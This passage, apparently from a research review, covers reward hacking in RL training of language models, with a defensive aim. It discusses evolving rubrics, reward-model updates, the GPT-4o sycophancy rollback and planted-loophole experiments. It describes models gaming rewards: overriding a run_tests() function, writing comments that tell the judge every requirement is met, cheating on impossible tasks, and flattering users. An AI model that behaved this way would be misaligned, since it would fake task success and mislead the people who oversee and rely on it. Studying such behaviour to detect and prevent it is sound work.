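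Developers can collect comparisons often without replacing the reward model each time. They could save pairs from several stages of training and use them all to train one replacement. The saved pairs would include examples of an exploit collected while it was still spreading, and the reward would not change often.

The planted habit made this test unusually hard, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the same process arises in ordinary training. Still, the result shows that replacing a reward model several times may not quickly remove a behaviour that accompanies good responses, even with pooled data and a fresh policy.

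### Updating the reward model continuously

Some developers make each replacement very small by updating the reward model alongside the policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this at every training step on maths problems. After updating the policy with GRPO, it trains the reward model to score a correct solution above an incorrect one.

A rule-based checker picks the correct solutions from the policy's own rollouts. In a test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all the correct answers. It is therefore a poor reward by itself but a good source of correct examples. A second language model then changes each chosen solution so that it reaches a wrong answer.

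Hong and colleagues report less reward hacking and better results than with a fixed reward model. Average accuracy improved by 0.54% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This supports keeping a reward model up to date, but it doesn't show that many small updates are better than a few large ones. The method also requires problems with known answers, which are often unavailable for the tasks where developers most need a reward model.

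*CoRe* (2026) applies the same idea to video generation. It argues that a fixed reward model fails because it gets no feedback on the new kinds of video that training produces, so the reward model should change with the generator. The source of that feedback also matters. Wang and colleagues describe work on a system called URPO, in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data.

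Frequent updates can also reinforce errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy affects its future reward by choosing what the reward model learns from next. They separate the full effect of writing a response y to a prompt x into two parts:

r_effective(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

The first part is the current reward. In the second, I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters from training on that response, and g is the direction of change that would most increase the policy's average reward. The angle brackets measure how closely the two align. Standard training uses only the first part, so it can keep reinforcing a response that the reward model currently overrates, even when training the reward model on an accurate judgement of that response would lower future scores.

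Gauthier and colleagues simulated this with a small neural network as the reward model, updating it in each of 4,000 iterations. The policy at first moved towards the best behaviour, then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Small, regular updates were therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

The reward model also learned from a store of only 50 examples. Five new ones replaced old ones in each iteration, so every example was gone after about ten iterations. Wolf and colleagues' results are a reason to keep more of the old data, although the simulation doesn't establish that forgetting caused the drift.

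### Blending old scores or moving past them

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose pushes in the opposite direction from a blend. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the old reward model probably overrated it, and the new one may still do so. In the simplest version of their method, the policy therefore trains on

r_new + γ · (r_new − r_old),

where γ is positive. Blending the two models instead gives r_new − a · (r_new − r_old), where a is the weight on the old model.

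Suppose the old reward model gives an exploit 5 points and the new one gives it 4, while both give an honest response 3.5. The new model alone still scores the exploit half a point above the honest response, and an equal blend of the two models scores it a full point above. Moving beyond the new score with γ = 1 lowers the exploit to 3, below the honest response. In this example, that corrects the old model's mistake sooner than a gradual handover, which would prolong it.

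However, if the new reward model is wrong, blending limits the damage, while the proposed method increases it. The better choice depends on whether the latest change in scores was an improvement. Developers can check this with trusted comparisons that neither reward model was trained on, including examples of exploits the current policy uses.

Gauthier and colleagues tested a more complex form of their method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In each iteration, the policy generated eight responses and was trained to imitate the one with the highest adjusted score. A judge model then compared their policy's answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness with those of a policy trained with standard iterated RLHF. Their policy won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374.

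A version that chose responses with access to the source of the true preferences did better, with 440 wins, 256 losses and 121 ties. This suggests that accurate information about the reward model's errors helps more than extrapolating from its recent changes. The experiment did not compare either version with a blend of old and new scores, so it gives only indirect evidence against phasing in a better reward model.

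### The GPT-4o rollback

Developers can also change the overall reward by adding a new source of feedback, which can unexpectedly change the balance between sources. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

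OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favoured more agreeable answers.

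Two changes to a reward can be safe separately but harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If user ratings are added as 30% of the total reward, the candid answer still leads by 0.10 (0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6). It also still leads if the main reward's margin is halved to 0.2 and user ratings are left out. With both changes, the candid answer trails by 0.04 (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6), and training reinforces flattery.

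Adding the ratings slowly, up to the same final weight, would help only if developers noticed the change in behaviour along the way. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Its general evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The user trial was not a very independent check on the new reward. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in a trial too. A gold reward needs a source that doesn't share the training reward's weakness.

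The case is good evidence that a changed mix of rewards can contribute to a serious failure in a widely used model, and that testing each change separately can miss it. It provides little evidence about the effects of changing a reward abruptly during training, because OpenAI did not report that the reward changed partway through a run and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The update reached users quickly, but that does not show how quickly the reward changed while the policy was learning.

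## Rewriting rubrics and adding criteria during training

With a rubric, developers can change one written criterion at a time, which gives them finer control than replacing a reward model. Several recent systems have a language model make these changes automatically, in some cases after every policy update. In the most relevant comparison, a rubric that evolved throughout training did only slightly better than its final version did when used from the start. The rubric's content therefore mattered much more than how it changed during training. Adding penalties for exploits as they appeared kept training useful for longer, but the policy found other exploits.

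### Why a fixed rubric stops working

Rubrics tend to saturate one criterion at a time. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a criterion as saturated when every rollout for a prompt gets full marks on it.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Every rollout meets eight of them, none meets the ninth, and half meet the tenth. The average score is a high 0.85, but only the tenth criterion affects the update, and standard GRPO treats it as if it were the whole reward. If the policy can meet that criterion with a trick, the other nine do nothing to discourage it.

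In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy exploits a fixed rubric. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with rewards from a cheap judge model. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger judge not used in training both graded the same answers to a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. When they trained on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a generic criterion such as "well-organized" on any prompt.

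Judges can give credit for things a response doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. When judging the edited responses, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, a criterion required asking where the patient lived, and the judge passed a response that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. Adding stricter criteria won't help much if the judge doesn't check them properly.

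### What changes and what stays fixed

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) both revise rubrics continually, though DR Tulu never removes its initial criteria. In their counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize, which adds written penalties without changing the reward model. The table compares these methods with the others.

| Method | When the reward changes | How much changes at once | What stays fixed | What the researchers measured |
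|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMARIS, Wu and colleagues | After every update by default | About 3 edits to a list of about 23 criteria | The wording of a set of anchor criteria | Final quality; a language model labelled suspected hacking |
| RARE, Tian and colleagues | When every rollout gets full marks on a criterion | Up to a set number of saturated criteria | All other criteria and the maximum reward | Final quality |
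| DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues | At every step, for each prompt sampled | New criteria enter and uninformative ones leave | The initial criteria | Quality during and after training |
| Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues | Every 5 steps, if a language model finds a new exploit | At most one new penalty of 0.5 points | The reward model | Hacking, as a benchmark score that falls while the reward model's score rises |
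| MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon | Between stages of training | Limited shifts in weight and some rewording | The original requirements | Hacking under a fixed rubric; final quality under the changing one |
| Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues | At every step, at random | 30% to 50% of criteria left out | The full rubric from which criteria are drawn | Hacking, using a stronger judge |

### Correcting exploits, then raising standards

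In AMARIS, a language model checks each rollout for signs of reward hacking and for requirements the policy has already mastered. The system summarises these findings, retrieves related summaries and past edits from a memory, and chooses a strategy for updating the rubric. A defensive update tries to stop an exploit, a curriculum update raises the standard after saturation, and a maintenance update is meant to keep the rubric stable. Anchor criteria are meant to stop the policy drifting too far while the rest of the rubric changes.

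Wu and colleagues classified 1,200 updates from three training runs of 400 steps each. Defensive updates made up 53% of updates in the first 80 steps and 9% in the last 80. Curriculum updates peaked at 53% in the middle of training, and maintenance updates reached 75% by the end.

However, the rubric kept changing even when the system chose maintenance. Maintenance updates averaged 2.5 edits each, compared with 2.9 for defensive updates and 3.3 for curriculum updates. Most maintenance edits reweighted, reworded or deleted criteria.

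A few edits can also abruptly tighten the criteria for a particular prompt. One prompt asked for exactly three bullet points, each under eight words, on why public-key cryptography matters. The policy had learned the format but wrote generic bullets such as "Protects important information". AMARIS cut the weight of the format criterion from 1.00 to 0.25, reworded another criterion to rule out repetition, and added two criteria worth 0.75 each for specific, informative content. By those weights, the generic answer's score would fall from 3.25 out of 3.25 to about 1.75 out of 4.00 in a single update. The policy learns from the new criteria only if some of its rollouts meet them.

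### An evolving rubric against its own final version

Wu and colleagues also tested whether it matters how the rubric changes during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under four conditions with the same data, algorithm and training budget. The table gives each condition's average score on seven benchmarks covering science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing.

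| Rubric used in training | One rubric for all prompts | A separate rubric for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First version throughout | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Edited during training, without memory | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Final version throughout | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| Edited during training, with memory | 54.8 | 55.1 |

Using the final rubric from the start gave 86% of the improvement with a shared rubric and 90% with separate ones. Letting the rubric evolve added only about 0.2 points. With the shared rubric, the two approaches differed by at most 0.4 points on any benchmark, while repeated evaluations of one trained model had standard deviations of about 0.3 to 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to correcting exploits first and raising standards later, but it could easily be noise.

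The policy also trained well when the final criteria applied from the first update. A rubric with about 23 weighted criteria gives partial credit, so even a weak policy's rollouts get different scores that it can learn from. The result would be surprising with a strict pass-or-fail reward.

In practice, developers couldn't have written the final rubric in advance, because it was produced during a full training run with the evolving rubric. The experiment also lacks a run that starts with the first version and later switches abruptly to the final one. Such a run would test the effect of an abrupt change more directly, and counting exploits afterward would show whether the switch encouraged hacking.

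Changing how often the rubric was updated made little difference either. The averages were 54.8 for updates every step or every two steps, 54.6 for every four, 54.2 for every six and 54.6 for every eight. If longer gaps were harmful, updating every eight steps should have scored lowest, but updating every six did. The experiment didn't control the size of the edits, so it can't show whether a few large changes work as well as many small ones.

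### Replacing only saturated criteria

RARE makes a more limited change. When every rollout for a prompt gets full marks on a criterion, a language model compares the rollouts and writes a replacement based on a difference in quality that the rubric doesn't yet cover. The judge scores the same rollouts on the new criterion, and the policy then trains on the revised rewards.

This limits how much reward a rollout can lose. If a rubric has ten criteria with equal maximum scores and RARE replaces one, no rollout's reward can fall by more than 0.1. The other nine criteria still contribute to differences in reward between rollouts. A second version of the method, which revises one rubric shared by many prompts, rejects any revision that changes the average reward too much. This rule is one of the few explicit limits on how much a revision can tighten the reward.

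Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write video scripts and averaged the results over four random seeds. Quality was 72.0 out of 100 with a fixed rubric for each prompt. When they replaced criteria, quality was 75.8 if the new criteria targeted flaws in the current scripts, 74.0 if they described desirable qualities and 74.6 with a mixture. For the shared rubric, they continued training from the same checkpoint with the old rubric or a revised one, and the revised one gave better scripts for all three types of video. The revision itself therefore seems to have helped, although these scores don't show whether the policy hacked its reward less.

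Waiting for full marks before removing a criterion can fail because the judge may be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training judge passed responses on about 40% of the criteria that the stronger judge marked as failed. A method like RARE could treat such a criterion as mastered and remove it.

Removing a criterion that the policy really has mastered also means that the reward no longer discourages the policy from failing it again, although Tian and colleagues report that later scripts still mostly met the earlier requirements. Keeping the old criterion is safer if developers have the resources for the extra judging, because it affects training again as soon as some rollouts fail it.

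### Keeping the criteria that vary most

DR Tulu trains a model to research a question and write a long answer with citations. It starts with criteria based on a web search and keeps them throughout training. At each step, a language model compares the rollouts for a prompt and proposes new criteria that reward strengths or penalise faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The system drops added criteria on which every rollout scores the same. If more than a fixed number remain, it keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviations.

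When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, average quality was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. Adding criteria therefore seems to become more useful as the policy changes, although they didn't count exploits in this comparison.

Selecting criteria by how much their scores vary may also reinforce an exploit. A pass-or-fail criterion varies most when half the rollouts pass it. If a spreading exploit lets rollouts pass a criterion they would otherwise fail, that criterion ranks highest when about half the rollouts contain the exploit. A penalty for the exploit would also rank highest then, so the effect depends largely on whether the system has already written one. If the exploit reaches every rollout, the penalty no longer varies and DR Tulu drops it. If a rollout without the exploit later appears, the penalty is no longer there to favour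 it.

Some evidence supports this concern. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria that vary most between rollouts. Late in training, its average score from the stronger judge was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary fixed rubric. When Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts, it scored 70.4, below the fixed rubric's 72.0. However, DR Tulu's own results were positive, and a method can easily do worse when other researchers adapt it to a new task.

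MetaRubric changes weights according to how often the policy fails, and it limits the changes. It groups similar criteria and multiplies each group's original weight by exp(τ). Between stages, τ changes by

η · (L − L_average),

where L is the group's failure rate, L_average is the average over groups and η sets the step size. With η = 0.5, a group that fails 60% of the time when the average is 30% gains about 16% in weight. Limits on τ keep an optional quality from outweighing a vital one. The system can also reword criteria, but only if the new wording improves agreement with trusted judgements on held-out cases.

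Fan and Yoon report that MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points compared with training with an ordinary judge. But they also changed how the judge gave credit, added a separate question-answering reward, and trained on altered versions of each prompt, so the gain can't be attributed to the limits on how the rubric changes.

### When one exploit replaces another

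Dynalize targets exploits more directly. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 rollouts and their scores, looking for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. If it finds one in at least two groups of rollouts, it can write a half-point penalty for it. Under the usual formula for reward models, half a point is the score difference between two responses when people prefer one of them 62% of the time. The penalty therefore outweighs a habit only if the habit raises the score by less than half a point.

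The table compares this with training on the reward model alone. Baldo and colleagues measured counselling quality with MindEval and creative writing quality with a separate benchmark of short stories.

| Task and method | Best score during training | Score after 200 steps | Fall from the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
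| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

With the penalties, quality improved for much longer, reached a higher peak, and later fell about 60% less in both tasks. Each penalty was introduced at full strength, so good results are possible even when criteria are added to the reward abruptly. The experiment did not test phasing the penalties in gradually.

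Common habits became less frequent but rarely disappeared, while less common ones often disappeared within a few steps. The system then removed the penalties for the habits that had disappeared, and sometimes had to restore one. In creative writing, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and another, worded slightly differently, at step 45.

A penalty can cause *displacement*, in which another exploit replaces the penalised one. Suppose 60% of rollouts use exploit A, which adds 0.5 to the reward, 5% use exploit B, which adds 0.4, and the rest are honest and gain nothing. The average gain is 0.32. Without division by the standard deviation, as in Dynalize, exploit B has an advantage of 0.08 and an honest response has −0.32. After a half-point penalty on A, the average gain drops to 0.02. Exploit B's advantage rises to 0.38, while an honest response's advantage is still slightly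 negative, at −0.02. Phasing in the penalty would slow this shift, but B would still score higher than an honest response until it was penalised too.

Baldo and colleagues checked the final counselling policies for all 20 habits that Dynalize had penalised. Replies from the policy trained without penalties showed more than four of these habits on average, compared with fewer than two for the Dynalize policy. The penalties therefore reduced the listed habits overall rather than only replacing one with another, although this count excludes exploits that the language model did not identify.

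Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the penalised habits and the rejected one had at least one, then trained a new policy. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties. They describe these as mostly different from the old ones, but about half closely resemble earlier penalties, including those for asking several questions at once and for explaining why a technique works. Others are clearly new, such as a penalty for praising the patient's insights as "useful". The new policy therefore seems to have kept some old exploits and found new ones.

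In the AMARIS runs, keyword stuffing declined and then became more common again. It was the main problem in 12 updates in the first fifth of training, 4 in the third and 6 in the fourth. These numbers are small, and Wu and colleagues recorded only one main problem per update, so keyword stuffing may have been recorded more often later only because other problems had faded.

### When a correction goes too far

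A correction can also produce the opposite fault. Several of the original penalties in Dynalize were for long-winded replies, and one penalty under the retrained reward model was for replies so short that they seemed dismissive. If developers then reverse the correction, the first fault may return, and repeated reversals make the rubric oscillate.

AMARIS reports this problem in a medical model that refused to answer safe questions. When asked whether to double the next dose of an antibiotic after missing one, the model told the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. Under the rubric at the time, this refusal could earn 3.25 of a possible 4.00 points for avoiding harm, avoiding dosing advice, recommending a professional and using cautious language.

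The system's memory contained a record of an earlier attempt to fix refusals with a broad penalty, which had reduced them but later led to overly direct answers to dangerous dosing questions. AMARIS therefore made a narrower change. It gave less weight to cautious language and referrals, rewarded standard advice combined with warning signs, and penalised refusal only when a question was clearly low-risk and the reply offered no next step. Under the new weights, the refusal would earn 1.90 points and a good answer 4.30.

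Wu and colleagues counted how often AMARIS undid an edit within eight steps, either by deleting or merging the criterion or by moving its weight back by at least 0.5. They found 118 reversals across three runs without memory and 75 with it. Memory also improved final quality, but it gave the system other useful information, so the improvement may not have come from the steadier rubric. Some reversals are also sensible because they undo bad edits.

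Small edits can still overshoot if they come too quickly. Suppose a policy takes ten updates to respond to a new penalty, and the system adds 0.25 points to the penalty after each update in which refusals are still common. By the time refusals fall, the penalty has reached 2.5 points, even if 0.5 would have been enough. Waiting to see the effect of one edit before making another avoids this. AMARIS sometimes waited, and the main reason for about a quarter of its maintenance updates was that a recent change was still under evaluation.

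### Changing the criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes the reward at every step without making it steadily stricter. It leaves out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria and scores all the rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria. This is meant to keep a shortcut aimed at one criterion from earning a reward every time.

Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, leaving out a fraction f of the criteria multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − f. This has no effect on which responses are better on average, but it adds noise with a variance of

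f(1 − f) · Σ w² · δ²,

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the response's result on it differs from the group's average. Suppose two responses are each four points above average, one because of a single criterion worth four points and the other because of four criteria worth one point each, with δ = 1 throughout. At f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first response and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less consistent signal from a response that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established explanation.

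Leaving out half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores were similar on medical questions and about two points higher on science questions, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. The policy still got worse after its peak, losing 16.4 points on science questions instead of 21.5. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

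Dropping similar criteria together worked even better. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement half the time, leaving no near-duplicate to reward the same shortcut.

These runs changed the scored criteria abruptly at every step, yet the policy's responses on science questions stayed more varied than with a fixed rubric (average entropy 0.35 versus 0.30). Sudden changes in a reward therefore don't always cause instability or encourage exploits. But these changes balanced out over time, and a criterion dropped at one step could return at the next. A tightening makes the reward stricter and keeps it that way, so a policy that can't meet the new criteria doesn't get easier steps later.

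## Checking for exploits before and after a change

Exploits tend to spread sooner when honest success is rare, and a stricter criterion makes honest success rarer. Developers can estimate much of the risk before the change by scoring recent rollouts under the new criterion and reading some of those that pass. But an exploit too rare to show up in a small sample can still become the policy's main behavior within a hundred updates, so developers also need to monitor the policy after the change.

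### Planted loopholes

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately leave a loophole in the reward and count how often the policy uses it. *Steering RL Training* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, about 20% of which it could solve at the start. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but the model could exploit a loophole by writing its own version of the function, which replaced the real one.

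Before training, the model hacked the reward, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. Within 80 to 100 updates, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. After 200 updates, the model hacked 79% of the time on new problems, and in another 14% of cases it gave a correct answer but also replaced the test function. The reward criterion never changed, so these runs show how fast an exploit can grow from a very low rate, but not what tightening the criterion does.

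Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the role of honest success more directly, using a similar loophole and two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. On medium and hard problems, both models ended up hacking most of the time. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still turned to hacking.

They then limited how many correct rollouts could affect each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner successful hacking took over in both models. The limit changes only how much reward comes from correct answers, not the problems or the definition of a correct answer. This makes it one of the closest available tests of what a stricter criterion might do, although each limit applied from the start of training rather than partway through.

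*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that provides RL training, comes even closer to changing the criterion itself. A one-billion-parameter model wrote short texts that had to pass checks such as using no commas and having exactly five sentences. The reward was also secretly higher for any text containing the word "silver", which was unrelated to the task. The table shows how long the word took to appear in half of the responses under different versions of the visible score.

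| Visible score | How the score behaved | Updates until half of responses used the word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stayed near zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | Full marks from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | Full marks from the start | 51 |
| Average of all the checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

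Removing partial credit (the difference between the first and fourth rows) made the hack happen 20 updates earlier. But the hack also spread fairly quickly when the visible score was saturated. In both cases, the visible score barely distinguishes one response from another, so the hidden word has more influence on the updates. A moderately difficult criterion gave the most protection.

Adding a requirement also backfired. Prime Intellect banned all words containing the letter "v", which should have ruled out "silver", but the ban made the visible score harder to improve, and the model took the reward for the hidden word. These results are limited as evidence about tightening because Prime Intellect gives a single figure for each setting, with no spread across seeds, and because the word earned its own reward, whereas most exploits work by satisfying the criterion in an unintended way.

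Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the run_tests() loophole again in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using ten seeds per setting. Including easier problems in training reduced hacking, with or without a penalty for detected hacks.

In 325 training runs with planted loopholes, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026, *SimHack*) found that starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many other problem orders did. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. Tightening the reward criterion smoothly could have the same effect, because honest solutions may still be rare by the end.

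Researchers have found that sampling more rollouts per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Larger groups also help a policy find its first honest passes under a strict criterion.

The difficulty of an exploit also affects how soon a model starts using it. In one experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a hint in the prompt gave away the answer. When the researchers replaced an answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model took longer to start exploiting the hint. Their explanation is that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to find than the real solution. Tightening the reward criteria can make hacking more likely, because it makes the real task harder and may leave the loophole as easy to find as before.

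Some policies hardly hack at all, though. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles that they could cheat on by editing the puzzle or its test, and only two learned to do so through RL alone. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. That environment had 26 kinds of exploit spread over about 750 problems. A single loophole that works on every problem, like the one in *Steering RL Training*, is probably much easier to learn.

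### Cheating by finished models

Other experiments measure how often a model cheats after training has ended. They can show how its behavior changes when an honest solution gets harder to reach, but not how an exploit spreads from one update to the next.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, where they could hack the games by looking up a hidden solution or exploiting a bug. For most models and games, hacking became more common as difficulty increased over five levels. Harder levels of Wordle allowed fewer guesses, so they tightened the criterion for success rather than using harder words. Each model played only ten games per level, so small differences between levels may be due to chance.

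*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass, so any pass means the model cheated. GPT-5, the best-performing model evaluated, cheated on 54.0% of tasks in one set. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

These results apply mainly to the period immediately after the criteria are tightened. Like the coding agent that keeps retrying after failed tests, a model may turn to an exploit it already knows before any update has reinforced it. RL may also make this more likely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which RL had turned into a reasoning model, with its sibling DeepSeek-V3, and found that R1-Zero hacked substantially more on identical tasks. One pair of models isn't enough to establish how large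 this effect usually is.

### Estimating the risk before a change

Developers can take seven steps when they tighten a criterion. No one has tested the whole sequence, but each step addresses a problem that has appeared in experiments or that follows from how GRPO works.

1. Score recent rollouts under the new criterion to predict the pass rate.
2. Read a random sample of those that pass and estimate the share that are exploits.
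3. Close the known loopholes and score the rollouts again.
4. Choose a new criterion that enough honest rollouts already meet.
5. Save a checkpoint.
6. Make the change, and change nothing else at the same time.
7. Watch the policy, then continue or go back.

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the first four steps. A judge model scores a policy's programs from 0 to 10. The pass mark is 6, and the developers want to raise it to 9. They take 2,048 recent rollouts, 16 for each of 128 prompts, and find that 410 of them, or 20%, would pass at a mark of 8. They read 20 of the 410 and find no exploits.

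That sample is too small to rule out an exploit share of 10%. If one pass in ten were an exploit, the chance of finding none in 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. To bring the chance below 5%, they need a sample of size n for which 0.9^n is at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4,

which means reading 29 passes. For other shares, the required number is roughly three divided by the share. Ruling out 5% takes 59 clean passes, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

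Suppose they read nine more, and one of them contains a comment telling the judge that the program meets every requirement. One in 29 is about 3%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. They then search all the rollouts for similar comments and find 33, all of which would pass wherever the pass mark is set.

| Pass mark | Rollouts that pass | Exploit share of passes | Honest pass rate | Informative groups after the fix |
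|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (current) | 1,434 | 2% | 68.4% | over 99% |
| 7 | 922 | 4% | 43.4% | over 99% |
| 8 | 410 | 8% | 18.4% | 96% |
| 9 | 61 | 54% | 1.4% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the developers have made the judge ignore such comments and that every prompt is equally hard. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the developers should count the informative groups directly from the re-scored rollouts. Raising the mark to 9 would leave most groups without a single pass. A mark of 8 is a reasonable next step, and the developers can re-score fresh rollouts before raising it further.

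An exploit that passes at every mark is easiest to find among the passes at the strictest one. In the table, 61 rollouts pass at a mark of 9, and reading just five of them would have turned up an exploit about 98% of the time. Developers should therefore start by reading rollouts that pass the strictest criterion they plan to use, even if they won't apply it yet. They still need to read passes at the next mark, because some exploits work only under a looser criterion.

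The calculation assumes that the sampled passes are independent and that readers recognise every exploit. Rollouts for the same prompt often use the same exploit, so it is better to read one pass from each of many prompts. If readers catch only 80% of exploits, ruling out a 10% exploit rate among passes takes 36 passes with no exploit found, instead of 29.

Even a careful sample would probably have missed the exploit in *Steering RL Training*. The honest success rate was about 20% and the hacking rate was 0.09%, so exploits made up at most about 0.45% of passes. A sample of 29 passes would contain no exploits about 88% of the time, and the researchers would have had to read about 670 passes for a 95% chance of finding one.

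Developers can look for rare exploits with less effort by using impossible tasks. They could write 100 prompts whose tests contradict the instructions and sample 16 rollouts for each. If the policy used an exploit in 0.09% of these rollouts, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one passed, and the developers would have to read only the rollouts that passed. They must keep these prompts out of training, because only an exploit could earn reward on them.

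If the policy first needs training on examples that meet the new criterion, developers should check those examples for cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on about 15,600 solutions that a stronger model had written and that had passed the tests. About 1.2% had passed by cheating. After this training, several models that had not hacked under RL alone began to hack, and two reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training one of those two models, hacking stayed near zero.

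### Closing known loopholes

The surest fix is to make an exploit impossible, for example by running the tests where the policy's code can't replace them. If that isn't practical, developers can detect the exploit and either penalise it or leave the rollouts that use it out of the update. In *Steering RL Training*, with a perfect detector, the hacking rate stayed at about zero under the penalty and rose to only 0.9% when hacks were left out. Models trained with these methods also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

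A penalty has to be larger when the detector misses some hacks. In that experiment, an undetected hack earned 3.5 points, a wrong but well-formatted answer earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With a detector that caught 90% of hacks, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, which is still better than a wrong answer. In one run, hacking increased rapidly for this reason. If the detector catches a share d of hacks, the penalty must exceed 3/d to make hacking worse than a wrong answer, where 3 is the difference between the 3.5 and 0.5 point rewards. That is about 3.3 points at 90% and 4.3 at 70%. A larger penalty also does more damage when the detector mistakenly flags honest work.

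Tightening a criterion can make a previously adequate penalty for hacking too small. Wong and colleagues estimate that, with a 90% accurate detector, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, because about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. If a stricter criterion cut that success rate to 10%, an honest attempt would earn only about 0.5, and hacking would earn more. Developers should recalculate their penalties using the pass rate they predict under the new criterion.

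In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, penalties of a quarter to three-quarters of the reward all brought hacking below 20%, even though a hack still earned more than a failed attempt. The smaller penalties were probably enough because the model could solve the puzzles honestly and kept getting better at it.

Developers also need to check the detector after the change. Wong and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training, because the policy learned to produce hacks the detector missed. Developers should keep reading random samples of passing rollouts, including those the detector has cleared.

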